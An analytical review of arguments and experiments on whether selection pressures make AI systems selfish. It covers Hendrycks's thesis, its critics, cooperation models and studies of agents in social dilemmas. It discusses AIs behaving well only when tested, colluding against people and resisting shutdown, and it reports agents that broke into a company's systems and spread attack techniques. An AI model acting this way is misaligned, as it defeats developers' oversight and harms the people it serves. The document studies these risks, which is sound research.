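Direct reciprocity favours helping when wb > c, where b is now the value to an AI of what people can give it in return. If w = 0.9, b = 3 and c = 1, the AI does better by cooperating. If it becomes so capable that human help is worth only 0.5 to it, it does better by defecting, even if it is certain to meet the same people again. Hendrycks compares this to how we treat ravens, which we rarely cooperate with because they have little to offer us.

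Hendrycks makes the same objection to indirect reciprocity, which requires qb > c. But here b comes from third parties, which could be other AIs. An AI that mistreated people might lose the cooperation of AIs that cared how people were treated. In discussing reciprocity, he expects AIs to cooperate with one another and leave people out, but he doesn't consider whether an AI's reputation among other AIs could depend on how it treats people. This omission is the weakest part of step 4. However, one of his proposed remedies is an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of cooperating AIs that would restrain selfish ones. He thinks it may be our best defence against them, but warns that its members could collude against people.

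Kin selection favours helping when rb > c, where r is relatedness, b is the recipient's gain and c is the helper's loss. Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion needs only that r is zero. People don't carry an AI's code, so r is zero and kin selection wouldn't favour an AI helping them, however large the benefit. He argues instead from overall similarity, saying that we are more closely related to cows than to AIs and wouldn't want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. The comparison is a fair warning, but r doesn't measure overall similarity. Two copies of the same AI have an r of 1, so selection would favour sacrifices between them whenever b > c.

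Group selection works against people once they stop contributing, because a group of people and AIs can beat a group of AIs only if the people add something. Chimpanzees cooperate within their troop and attack other troops, and Hendrycks similarly expects AIs to regard one another, but not people, as members of their own group.

He also considers whether more intelligent AIs would work out for themselves that they should treat people well. For that to happen, reason must be able to discover moral truths, those truths must be good for humans, and AIs must act on them. He thinks any of these might be true, but that relying on all three would be reckless.

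### Concern that outlasts its usefulness

In *The Evolution of Morality* (2007), the philosopher Richard Joyce points out that evolved behaviour need not be adaptive, because selection produces psychological mechanisms, and one that was useful on the whole can also produce behaviour that isn't. One reader of Hendrycks's paper applied this to AI. AIs might learn to care about people while people still have something to offer, and keep caring afterwards. Or they might learn to care about one another in a way broad enough to include us. Some humans campaign against factory farming even though the animals can't repay them, and the benefits of cooperation don't explain this.

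This is a good objection to the claim that AIs will help people only where helping spreads the AI. It doesn't show that concern for people would last, because that depends on how much the concern reduces the AI's copying. If looking after people reduced an AI's copies by 0.1%, selection would need about 9,200 generations to act on the difference. That would take 177 years at one generation a week, but less than a week at one a minute.

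### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. To show that it will act on AI, he uses a broad sense that includes a breeder choosing which puppies to keep, but to predict what it will produce, he relies on what happens under blind selection, where nobody chooses.

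Boudry and Friederich regard AI as domesticated because people control its reproduction, which is how biologists usually define domestication in animals. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself with small changes. Breeders have made dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing those that attacked people. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated doesn't mean safe, since an army could select AIs for killing just as some breeders select dogs for viciousness.

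Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection. He argues that competition often dictates what developers select, so calling their choices artificial makes little difference. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive markets because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. For example, Pan Am's legal settlements after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. They admit that AI is harder to regulate because it has many more uses and its workings are poorly understood, but breeders were able to choose which animals to breed without knowing about DNA.

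The comparison with breeding works best when the breeder can see the traits that matter. Darwin, whom Boudry and Friederich quote, wrote that man "can act only on external and visible characters". Unlike a dog, an advanced AI might know what its developers are selecting for. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that ran its engines differently during emissions tests. An AI that behaved well only during tests would pass them, and its developers would keep it.

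Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI with selfish motives to hide must already be selfish, so deception can't explain how it became selfish. For selection to make it selfish, the trait would have to grow over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good answer to the claim that selection creates selfishness, but a weaker one to the worry that motives could drift. If Ames and Burke behave identically in every test, a breeder who began with Ames could end up with Burke by chance.

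Both sides, including Boudry and Friederich, think that if AIs "went feral" and copied themselves without supervision, a long contest among them would produce AIs that seek dominance and resist being switched off. But ideas can spread among AIs without supervision even when a company controls which models exist. This happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, notes that official reports do not suggest that the agents made full copies of themselves. They did pass on attack techniques through a shared message board, along with one agent's mistaken belief about how their task was scored, which later agents accepted.

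### A demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen responded to Hendrycks in April 2023 in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*. He reported that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and asked why someone so worried had offered verbal arguments instead of a formal model. He wanted the model to include two things:

- People will spread the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. They already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and few people want a ruthless assistant.
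- People can write contracts that pay an AI by results. In economic theory, such a contract can get full effort out of an agent that doesn't mind risk, even if nobody can watch it work.

Both are forms of enforcement. Cowen expects them to work at least for a while and leaves open what happens after that. They work only if people can decide which AIs spread and can withhold something the AIs want. Selecting AIs that please people also has the same weakness as partner choice, because Burke can please people as much as Ames can.

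Two papers from 2026 supply parts of the model Cowen asked for. Chassang leaves out human choice and asks whether AIs could keep one another aligned. Each agent in his model grows either barley or hops and needs a partner with the other crop to brew beer. Each agent sends a share of its beer to people and uses the rest to acquire more farms, so generous agents spread more slowly. A short list of written principles, called a constitution, guides each agent, and agents can read each other's constitutions before they trade. People choose the first constitutions and have no control after that.

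Selfish agents expand faster than agents that simply share with people, and so replace them. Refusing to trade with selfish agents helps, but it allows second-order free-riders, which share with people but trade with anyone. Nobody punishes them, so they can multiply and let selfish agents back in. Chassang shows that a self-referring rule solves this. Its followers share, and trade only with agents that share and follow the same rule. When nearly everyone follows it, a newcomer with any weaker rule finds almost no trading partners.

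This rule resists a few selfish mutants but not many. If a fraction e of agents are selfish, the rule's followers earn (1 − s)(1 − e) for expansion on average, and selfish agents earn e. With s = 1/2, followers do better only while fewer than a third of agents are selfish. Chance mutations are therefore more likely to turn a population of followers selfish than to turn a selfish population back. With ten agents and very rare mutations, Chassang's formula implies that the population would follow the rule only about 0.2% of the time in the long run.

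His remedy is an agent he calls a pragmatic norm enforcer. When its own kind is in a large enough majority, it shares with people and shuts others out. Otherwise it behaves like a selfish agent. With s = 1/2, the majority must be at least two thirds. Pragmatic enforcers never do worse than selfish agents, and if mutations are rare enough, the population consists entirely of them at least about half the time.

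Chassang also ran the game with 100 agents that used an OpenAI language model to make their decisions and revise their constitutions. He ran it ten times from each starting constitution, for 100 rounds each time. Every starting constitution required agents to return half their beer to people, though the pragmatic one allowed 30% when the partner wasn't committed to sharing.

| Starting constitution | Beer brewed | Beer sent to people | Share sent |
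|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 17,016 | 2,371 | 14% |
| Share, and refuse partners who don't | 15,787 | 3,412 | 22% |
| Also refuse partners without such a rule | 13,034 | 3,472 | 27% |
| Pragmatic version | 13,162 | 4,334 | 33% |

Enforcement reduced the amount of beer because agents refused more trades, but people still received more. The share declined over time in every version, and with the first three constitutions it was about 6% in the last 20 rounds.

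The model gives demanding conditions under which something like Hendrycks's Leviathan could protect people who have nothing to offer. Agents have to need one another, so the protection fails if a few large producers can do everything themselves. Agents also have to see one another's real principles. Punishing free-riders made human groups more successful, but sharing with people doesn't help a group of AIs grow, so competition between groups wouldn't help sustain the protection.

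*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models people who choose an AI to play a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma for them. A moral AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI does whatever its user wants. Players can see each other's AIs but not each other's preferences. Some people are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation for itself and want to cooperate if they think their partner is likely to. Human preferences that bring higher material payoffs spread over time, while the AIs don't evolve.

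In an example using the paper's illustrative payoffs, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at an extra 3 and make up a third of the population. Without AI, they don't trust strangers enough to cooperate, so everyone defects and earns 1. Once moral AI is available, 60% of conditional cooperators choose it, because other conditional cooperators will cooperate with anyone who visibly can't defect. Selfish people never choose it but can exploit those who do, so they now earn 1.8 on average, while conditional cooperators earn 1.16.

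Both groups earn more than before, but selfish people gain more, so selection increases their share. Conditional cooperators decline to one in six, at which point nobody finds moral AI worth using and everyone defects again. If moral AI had never existed, conditional cooperators would have remained a third of the population. Hendrycks expects constrained AIs to lose because constraints are a handicap. In this model, people want the AI because it is constrained, and demand disappears because those people become rarer.

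The result changes if people can refuse a partner. One possible outcome is that everyone, including the selfish, uses moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Everyone then earns 3, so selection favours no one. Other outcomes still favour the selfish, and the model doesn't predict which one a society would reach. Ao and Wu's mechanism is also probably slow compared with changes in AI, because human preferences have to spread through a population.

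### Maternal instincts

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts. He doubted that people could keep smarter systems submissive, and told a conference in Las Vegas that a baby and its mother are the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He said he didn't know how to build such instincts.

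The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with this framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, favored building cooperative relationships between people and AIs over instilling values in the AIs. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more sympathetic. He wanted engineers to hardwire AIs to pursue only the objectives people give them, within limits that include empathy and submission to humans.

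Hinton's example of mothers and babies works because kin selection made mothers respond to babies who can't punish them. Kin selection won't produce the same response in AIs, because they aren't genetically related to humans (r = 0), so a designer would have to supply a substitute.

Suppose that an AI loses c copies by caring for people, but gains k copies for each unit of the benefit b that they receive. Selection then favours care when kb > c, so k replaces r in Hamilton's rule. Descent fixes r at 1/2 for a mother and child, but developers would choose k, and it would fall to zero if they stopped rewarding care. Hendrycks similarly proposes making AIs' propagation depend heavily on people. He thinks this could help in the short term, but expects AIs to evolve ways around it eventually.

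Choosing a large k would not be enough. The designer would also have to reproduce other features of parenthood, and improve on some of them:

- **Outcomes must count, not approval.** A baby doesn't rate its mother, and her descendants depend on whether it survives. If developers copied the AIs that users rated highest, selection would favour whatever raises ratings, including flattery.
- **Care must count when nobody seems to be watching.** If an AI can tell which situations affect its copying, selection can favour one that cares only in those. Developers would need to measure how people fared later, in ways the AI couldn't predict.
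- **Neglect must be disastrous for the AI.** Unconditional care does better than calculated care only when mistaken neglect loses far more than wasted help. If neglect merely reduced an AI's copies slightly, selection could favour working out when care isn't worthwhile.
- **Each person must count.** Human parents sometimes give up on a sickly infant for the sake of their other children. An AI selected on total human welfare could do the same to some of us, so a designer would have to make losing one person worse than any gain to the others could offset.
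- **Independence must count too.** Children grow up and make their own decisions, while people would remain the weaker party indefinitely. An AI selected only to keep us safe and healthy might decide everything for us, which is the kind of outcome Li's objection warns against.

Even then, selection might produce an AI like Dunn, which looks after people to avoid an internal penalty and could learn to switch that penalty off. Hinton wants AIs that really care about people, so the designer would also need to give AIs the chance to switch the penalty off during selection and keep those that left it on.

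### Choosing the selection environment

Hendrycks's argument implies that no developer can decide alone which traits competition favors. A company can select for kindness, but its choice soon stops mattering if its AIs lose customers to less scrupulous ones. He therefore urges companies and governments to cooperate to reduce competition. He also advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's power to decide which AIs spread. Boudry and Friederich worry less about competition itself. Their argument implies that people should keep control of every decision to copy, release or retire an AI, and should use regulation, liability and consumer demand to reward the traits they want.

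Chassang's results matter most if that control fails. They support designing AIs as a population of many producers that depend on one another, have principles others can check, and are ready to refuse to deal with AIs that abandon people. Ao and Wu's results suggest that people who use constrained AIs should also be free to refuse partners who don't use them.

These recommendations can conflict. A mother wouldn't stop feeding her baby just because most other mothers had, but Chassang's pragmatic enforcers survive by doing something close to that. An AI with the maternal instinct Hinton recommends would resemble the agents that simply share, and those lost ground fastest in Chassang's experiment. It could last if people went on deciding which AIs to copy, if other AIs refused to deal with those that neglected people, or if it had no competitors and so faced no selection. In that last case,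 its treatment of people would depend on whether its concern for them was strong enough to work without enforcement.

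## Experiments with evolved and trained artificial agents

With artificial agents, experimenters can approximate a test that is impossible with people, which is to breed a population for a thousand generations under one set of rules and then give one member Glaucon's ring of invisibility. They decide who meets whom, who can punish and which agents have offspring. After selection, they can save a copy of the population, switch off punishment and see what the same agents do. They can also make one agent faster or better informed than its partners.

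To show how much of the cooperation produced by selection remains when an agent becomes stronger than its peers, an experiment would have to test motives as well as behaviour, remove enforcement after selection, and make some agents stronger than others.

### Evolving what agents find rewarding

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) used selection to determine what agents find rewarding. Their agents learned by reinforcement, trying actions and repeating those that brought more reward. Five agents at a time played one of two games for 1,000 steps. In Cleanup, apples grow only while a river is clean, and an agent that leaves the orchard to clean it earns nothing for the work. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, and a patch picked bare never recovers. Each apple gives a reward of 1. Agents could also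 tag one another, which took 1 from the tagger's reward and 50 from the target's, so an agent could punish a free-rider at little loss to itself.

Each agent's reward combined what it earned in the game with an intrinsic reward, which a tiny neural network calculated from what all five players had recently earned. Agents inherited the network's settings, so one might be born finding other agents' apples rewarding. During its life, an agent learned to increase its total reward. Offspring also copied much of what their parents had learned, which animals can't inherit genetically. Fitness was apples minus tagging penalties, so the intrinsic reward affected what agents did but didn't count towards fitness.

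| How agents met | Intrinsic reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At random | None | Total of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| At random | Each agent has its own | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Cooperators with cooperators | None | No better in either game |
| Cooperators with cooperators | Each agent has its own | Very high totals |
| At random | All five players share one, selected on the group's total | Equally high totals |

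The second row fits the theory that selection favours selfishness when agents meet at random and cannot see one another's preferences. In the fourth, the researchers sorted agents by how cooperative they had recently been, so agents could not deceive one another about this. In the fifth, assortment by preference was complete. All five players in a game had the same preference, so a preference for other agents' apples never faced a selfish one in the same game.

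The intrinsic rewards that evolved in the fifth version differed between the games. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to find others' rewards rewarding, which is roughly a positive α. In Harvest, the evolved rewards were more complicated, perhaps because agents also had to keep others from picking too much.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to observing a selected motive, but a learning rule is not a desire. An agent that gets a reward for its neighbours' apples may have learned only to clean rivers, as Cole learned to leave a basket. Wang and colleagues could have tested for this by making apples useless to some players. They also kept tagging available throughout, so the results don't show whether the agents would have cooperated without it.

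### Preferences that designers choose

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) lists this work among methods that add social preferences to the rewards of a game. In the two later studies described here, the researchers set the preferences themselves and did not use selection.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, gave pairs of agents a concern for both the partner's reward and equality. In Cleanup, an agent that expected x for itself and y for its partner valued the outcome at

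(0.3 × x^0.2 + 0.7 × y^0.2)^5.

The agent weights its partner's reward more than twice as heavily as its own, and the small exponent penalises inequality. The agent values five apples each at 5, but ten for itself and none for its partner at about 0.02.

| What agents valued | Cleanup runs in which both cleaned | Reward per step in Cleanup | Reward per step in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own reward | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
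| The pair's average reward | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Their own reward, with a dislike of inequality | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| The partner's reward and equality | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.72 |

The Cleanup results come from a harder version of the game in which cleaning failed half the time. In the normal version, both agents with the combined preference cleaned in six of ten runs. Wei and colleagues report that these agents tended not to punish free-riders, so their cooperation probably did not depend much on enforcement.

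The researchers found the weights by trying several combinations, and agents with different weights never competed for survival. A weight of 0.7 on a partner is about twice the 1/3 that theory predicts for siblings. So the scores show that agents who care this much cooperate well with each other, but they are not evidence that selection would produce such agents.

All these agents could read one another's rewards, which real agents can't do. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, removed that assumption. Each agent learned to predict its own rewards and then used the same predictor to judge how well others were doing, much as a fisherman might judge a neighbour's hunger by imagining his own basket empty. The researchers compared these agents with selfish learners and with agents that could read true rewards. They used three games:

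- **Escape Room.** Three of five agents must each give up 1 to pull a lever, and the other two can then leave through a door and gain 10 each. The best possible total is 17. Selfish learners never pulled the lever and scored 0. The best agents that estimated others' rewards reached 17, as did agents that read them.
- **Clean Up.** This is a version of Cleanup. Selfish learners rarely cleaned. Agents that estimated rewards gathered about as many apples as those that read them.
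- **Commons Harvest.** This is a version of Harvest with seven agents. The best agents that estimated rewards doubled the selfish learners' total, but some agents that read true rewards did better still.

A group could earn a high total reward and share it very unequally. In the most productive group in Clean Up, each agent valued the average reward of the others. The group gathered 1,530 apples, but its two poorest members did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Agents that disliked inequality and estimated one another's rewards gathered about 12% fewer apples but divided both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. Agents that care about an average can let one member of the group do badly, and a parent who cares about all the children may similarly give up on one.

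A dislike of inequality could also be harmful. In Commons Harvest, agents that had this dislike and could read true rewards either almost stopped harvesting or fired penalty beams at one another. Their average total was −1,935. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the firing to a dislike of being behind, which gives an agent a reason to attack anyone who is ahead.

### Language models in social dilemmas

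Language models can also play these games from written instructions. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, selected among such agents over ten generations. In each generation, 12 agents took turns as donor and recipient for 12 rounds, and the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. No two agents met more than once, so cooperation depended on reputation. A donor saw what the recipient had last given, what that recipient's partner had given before that, and what the partner's own partner had given earlier still. The richer half survived, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors'.

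Every agent in a run used the same model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation grew in three of five runs, the ones in which the first generation gave away on average at least half of what it had. With GPT-4o, it declined slightly in all five runs. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, it sometimes rose and then fell sharply. When donors could also spend resources to punish, Claude agents ended up richer on average, although they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

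Vallinder and Hughes also tried showing donors only the recipient's last gift. Cooperation grew less among Claude agents and stopped growing among Gemini agents. Because donors had this short record from the first generation, the result shows what evolves under weak monitoring. Agents that evolved under strong monitoring might behave differently when it lapses. Selection acted only on short written strategies, while the model that wrote and followed them stayed the same.

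*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared single-round play with several ways of making cooperation worthwhile. Six versions of language models played four games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 2 and c = 1. The researchers then calculated what would happen if better-scoring models became more common. Below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

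| | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **Single round** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repeated rounds with the same partner** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **A mediator that players can let choose for them** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts with agreed payments** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Reputation with changing partners was less effective, with payoffs of 0.32 when players saw only their partner's record and 0.23 when they also saw the records of the partner's earlier partners. The researchers couldn't calculate selection for these versions.

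In single-round games, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, nearly always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games, and selection removed it, as Hendrycks would predict. In repeated play, selection favoured cooperation. The chance of another round was 0.8, well above the 0.5 at which cooperation starts to benefit a player in this Prisoner's Dilemma.

Tewolde and colleagues didn't test the selected population in single rounds, but nearly all of its cooperation would probably have disappeared there. Selection changed only how common each model was, and the models that did best in repeated play were among those that defected in single rounds. In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified their choices by their own gain, but this is weak evidence about their motives because the researchers had told them to maximise their own points.

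Other work suggests that some models' tendencies persist despite contrary instructions. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that Claude stayed cooperative even when the prompt described it as selfish. It also reports that models' preferred strategies changed with the language the prompt was written in. A motive shouldn't depend on that language, so these games at least partly measure responses to wording.

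### Punishment and managers

Evidence is mixed on whether punishment makes language models cooperate. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of agents played a five-player version of Fehr and Gächter's shared-fund game. In some games, one agent was a manager that could see each contribution and fine or reward workers. The researchers counted any contribution above zero as cooperation. Agents using Grok 3 cooperated 16% of the time without a manager and 100% with one.

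In that comparison, agents in the groups with managers could also talk to each other, so the manager may not explain the whole difference. Without any manager, talking alone raised Grok's cooperation from 4.5% to 95%. Groups that mixed different models give a better comparison because they could talk with or without a manager. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mixture that included Qwen, a model that never contributed in the baseline test, but barely changed it in the one mixture without Qwen. Most models therefore didn't need a manager in that setting. A group could also sustain cooperation with one unwilling member, since four Claude agents and one Qwen agent cooperated 99.5% of the time.

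Managers had power that workers lacked, so the study provides limited evidence about how agents use an advantage. When managers received a salary, agents using five of the six models offered private favours to win or keep the role. Workers could vote managers out, but groups using a single model never did so in 27 elections. Seyedin and colleagues also report that, with most of the models, agents broke their promises more often when punishment was anonymous.

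*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that adding punishment to a shared-fund game raises people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but lowers those of language-model agents by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. How much punishment an agent received in one round had almost no relation to how much it dealt out in the next.

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) did remove punishment partway through a simulation in which ten agents shared a resource that grew back over time. After punishment ended at step 15, cooperation collapsed and the agents used up the resource faster. But these agents followed simple rules that the researchers had written, and the researchers ran the simulation to check that it reproduced what happens among people. The result shows how agents designed to respond to punishment behave without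 it, which is less informative than seeing what selection would have produced.

### When a model thinks it is being tested

Testing is a form of monitoring for a language model, because developers who see bad behaviour in a test can retrain the model or decide not to release it. A model that believes it is in ordinary use is therefore in a similar position to Fultz's students with their sealed envelopes.

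Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined whether six openly available models could tell tests from real conversations. They compared each model's internal activity when it was told it was talking to a real user with its activity when it was told it was talking to an AI evaluator. They built a measure from sixteen pairs of such prompts, then applied it to real conversations and to questions from an honesty test. At each model's best layer, the measure ranked a random test question as more test-like than a random conversation more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

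At least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that the model thought it was being tested, and what a model wrote about a question was almost unrelated to the internal measure. Developers therefore can't rely on what a model writes to tell whether it has recognised a test. When the researchers pushed the internal activity towards "test", the models they tried this on mentioned tests more often, so the measure captures something that affects what models write. It may also partly capture differences in topic and style, since test questions read differently from ordinary conversations.

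Heidari and colleagues measured recognition, but not whether it made the models behave better. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, examined that question with OpenAI in a study published in September 2025. They trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from users. Covert actions became much rarer, but the trained models also recognised tests more often in their written reasoning. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions fell if the model thought it was being tested and rose if it didn't.

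This is the closest these studies come to Glaucon's ring, because the researchers changed only what an already trained model believed about being watched. The model's behaviour resembles Burke's more than Ames's. An agent that recognised a test would have more reason to behave well if it feared detection, but less if it cared only about people, because nobody real would benefit. Another explanation is that the model has learned what kind of answer a test calls for and gives it without any goal, as Cole might if his father had left fish only on feast days.

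When a model mentions that it is being tested, its results are harder to interpret, whatever the explanation. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in Anthropic's 2026 documentation in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned this so often.

### The experiment that nobody here has run

| Study | What it tests | Enforcement removed after selection? | Any agent stronger than its partners? |
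|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Behaviour and inherited rewards | No | No |
| Wei and colleagues | Behaviour under a designed motive | No selection | No |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Behaviour under a designed motive | No selection | No |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Behaviour and written strategies | No | No |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Behaviour and stated reasons | No, but the same models also played without it | No |
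| *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* | Behaviour under different prompts | No selection | No |
| Seyedin and colleagues | Behaviour | No selection, but some groups had no manager | Managers had more power |
| *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* | Behaviour | No selection | No |
| *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* | Behaviour | Removed, but no selection | No |
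| Heidari and colleagues | Recognition of tests | No | No |
| Apollo Research and OpenAI | Behaviour and written reasoning | Belief about monitoring changed after training | No |

None of these studies does all three things. An experiment that did all three could start from Cleanup and evolve intrinsic rewards in several separate populations. One population might have random partners and tagging, another might have lasting partnerships, and a third might let agents see one another's intrinsic rewards before choosing partners. Tagging should work reliably throughout, since selection would otherwise favour agents that exploit its failures.

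The experimenter would then keep the evolved intrinsic rewards, erase everything the agents had learned, and train them again in a game without tagging. If the agents still learned to clean the river, they would be doing so because of their inherited rewards. A second group could play the same game but keep its learned behaviour. If that group cleaned at first and gradually stopped, its cooperation would have been a habit that punishment sustained.

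Next, she would make one agent stronger by letting it move twice as fast and take apples from others, who couldn't tag it or get away. As with the neighbour's boat, the stronger agent would need an α of at least 0.5 to leave them alone. She could vary how many apples are lost in the theft to measure how much concern each population had evolved.

Tests of the agents' motives would be modeled on those used with people. If apples became useless to the partners, an agent like Ames would stop providing them and one like Cole would carry on. If the intrinsic reward depended on seeing the partners, an agent like Dunn would learn to keep them out of view. The experimenter could also offer agents a switch that turned the intrinsic reward off. She could let the strong agents' descendants compete with one another and count how many generations their concern lasted.

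Language models could take part in a version of this, but they might recognise that it is an experiment and change their behaviour. The small agents that play Cleanup can't do this, but they may be too simple to care about others.
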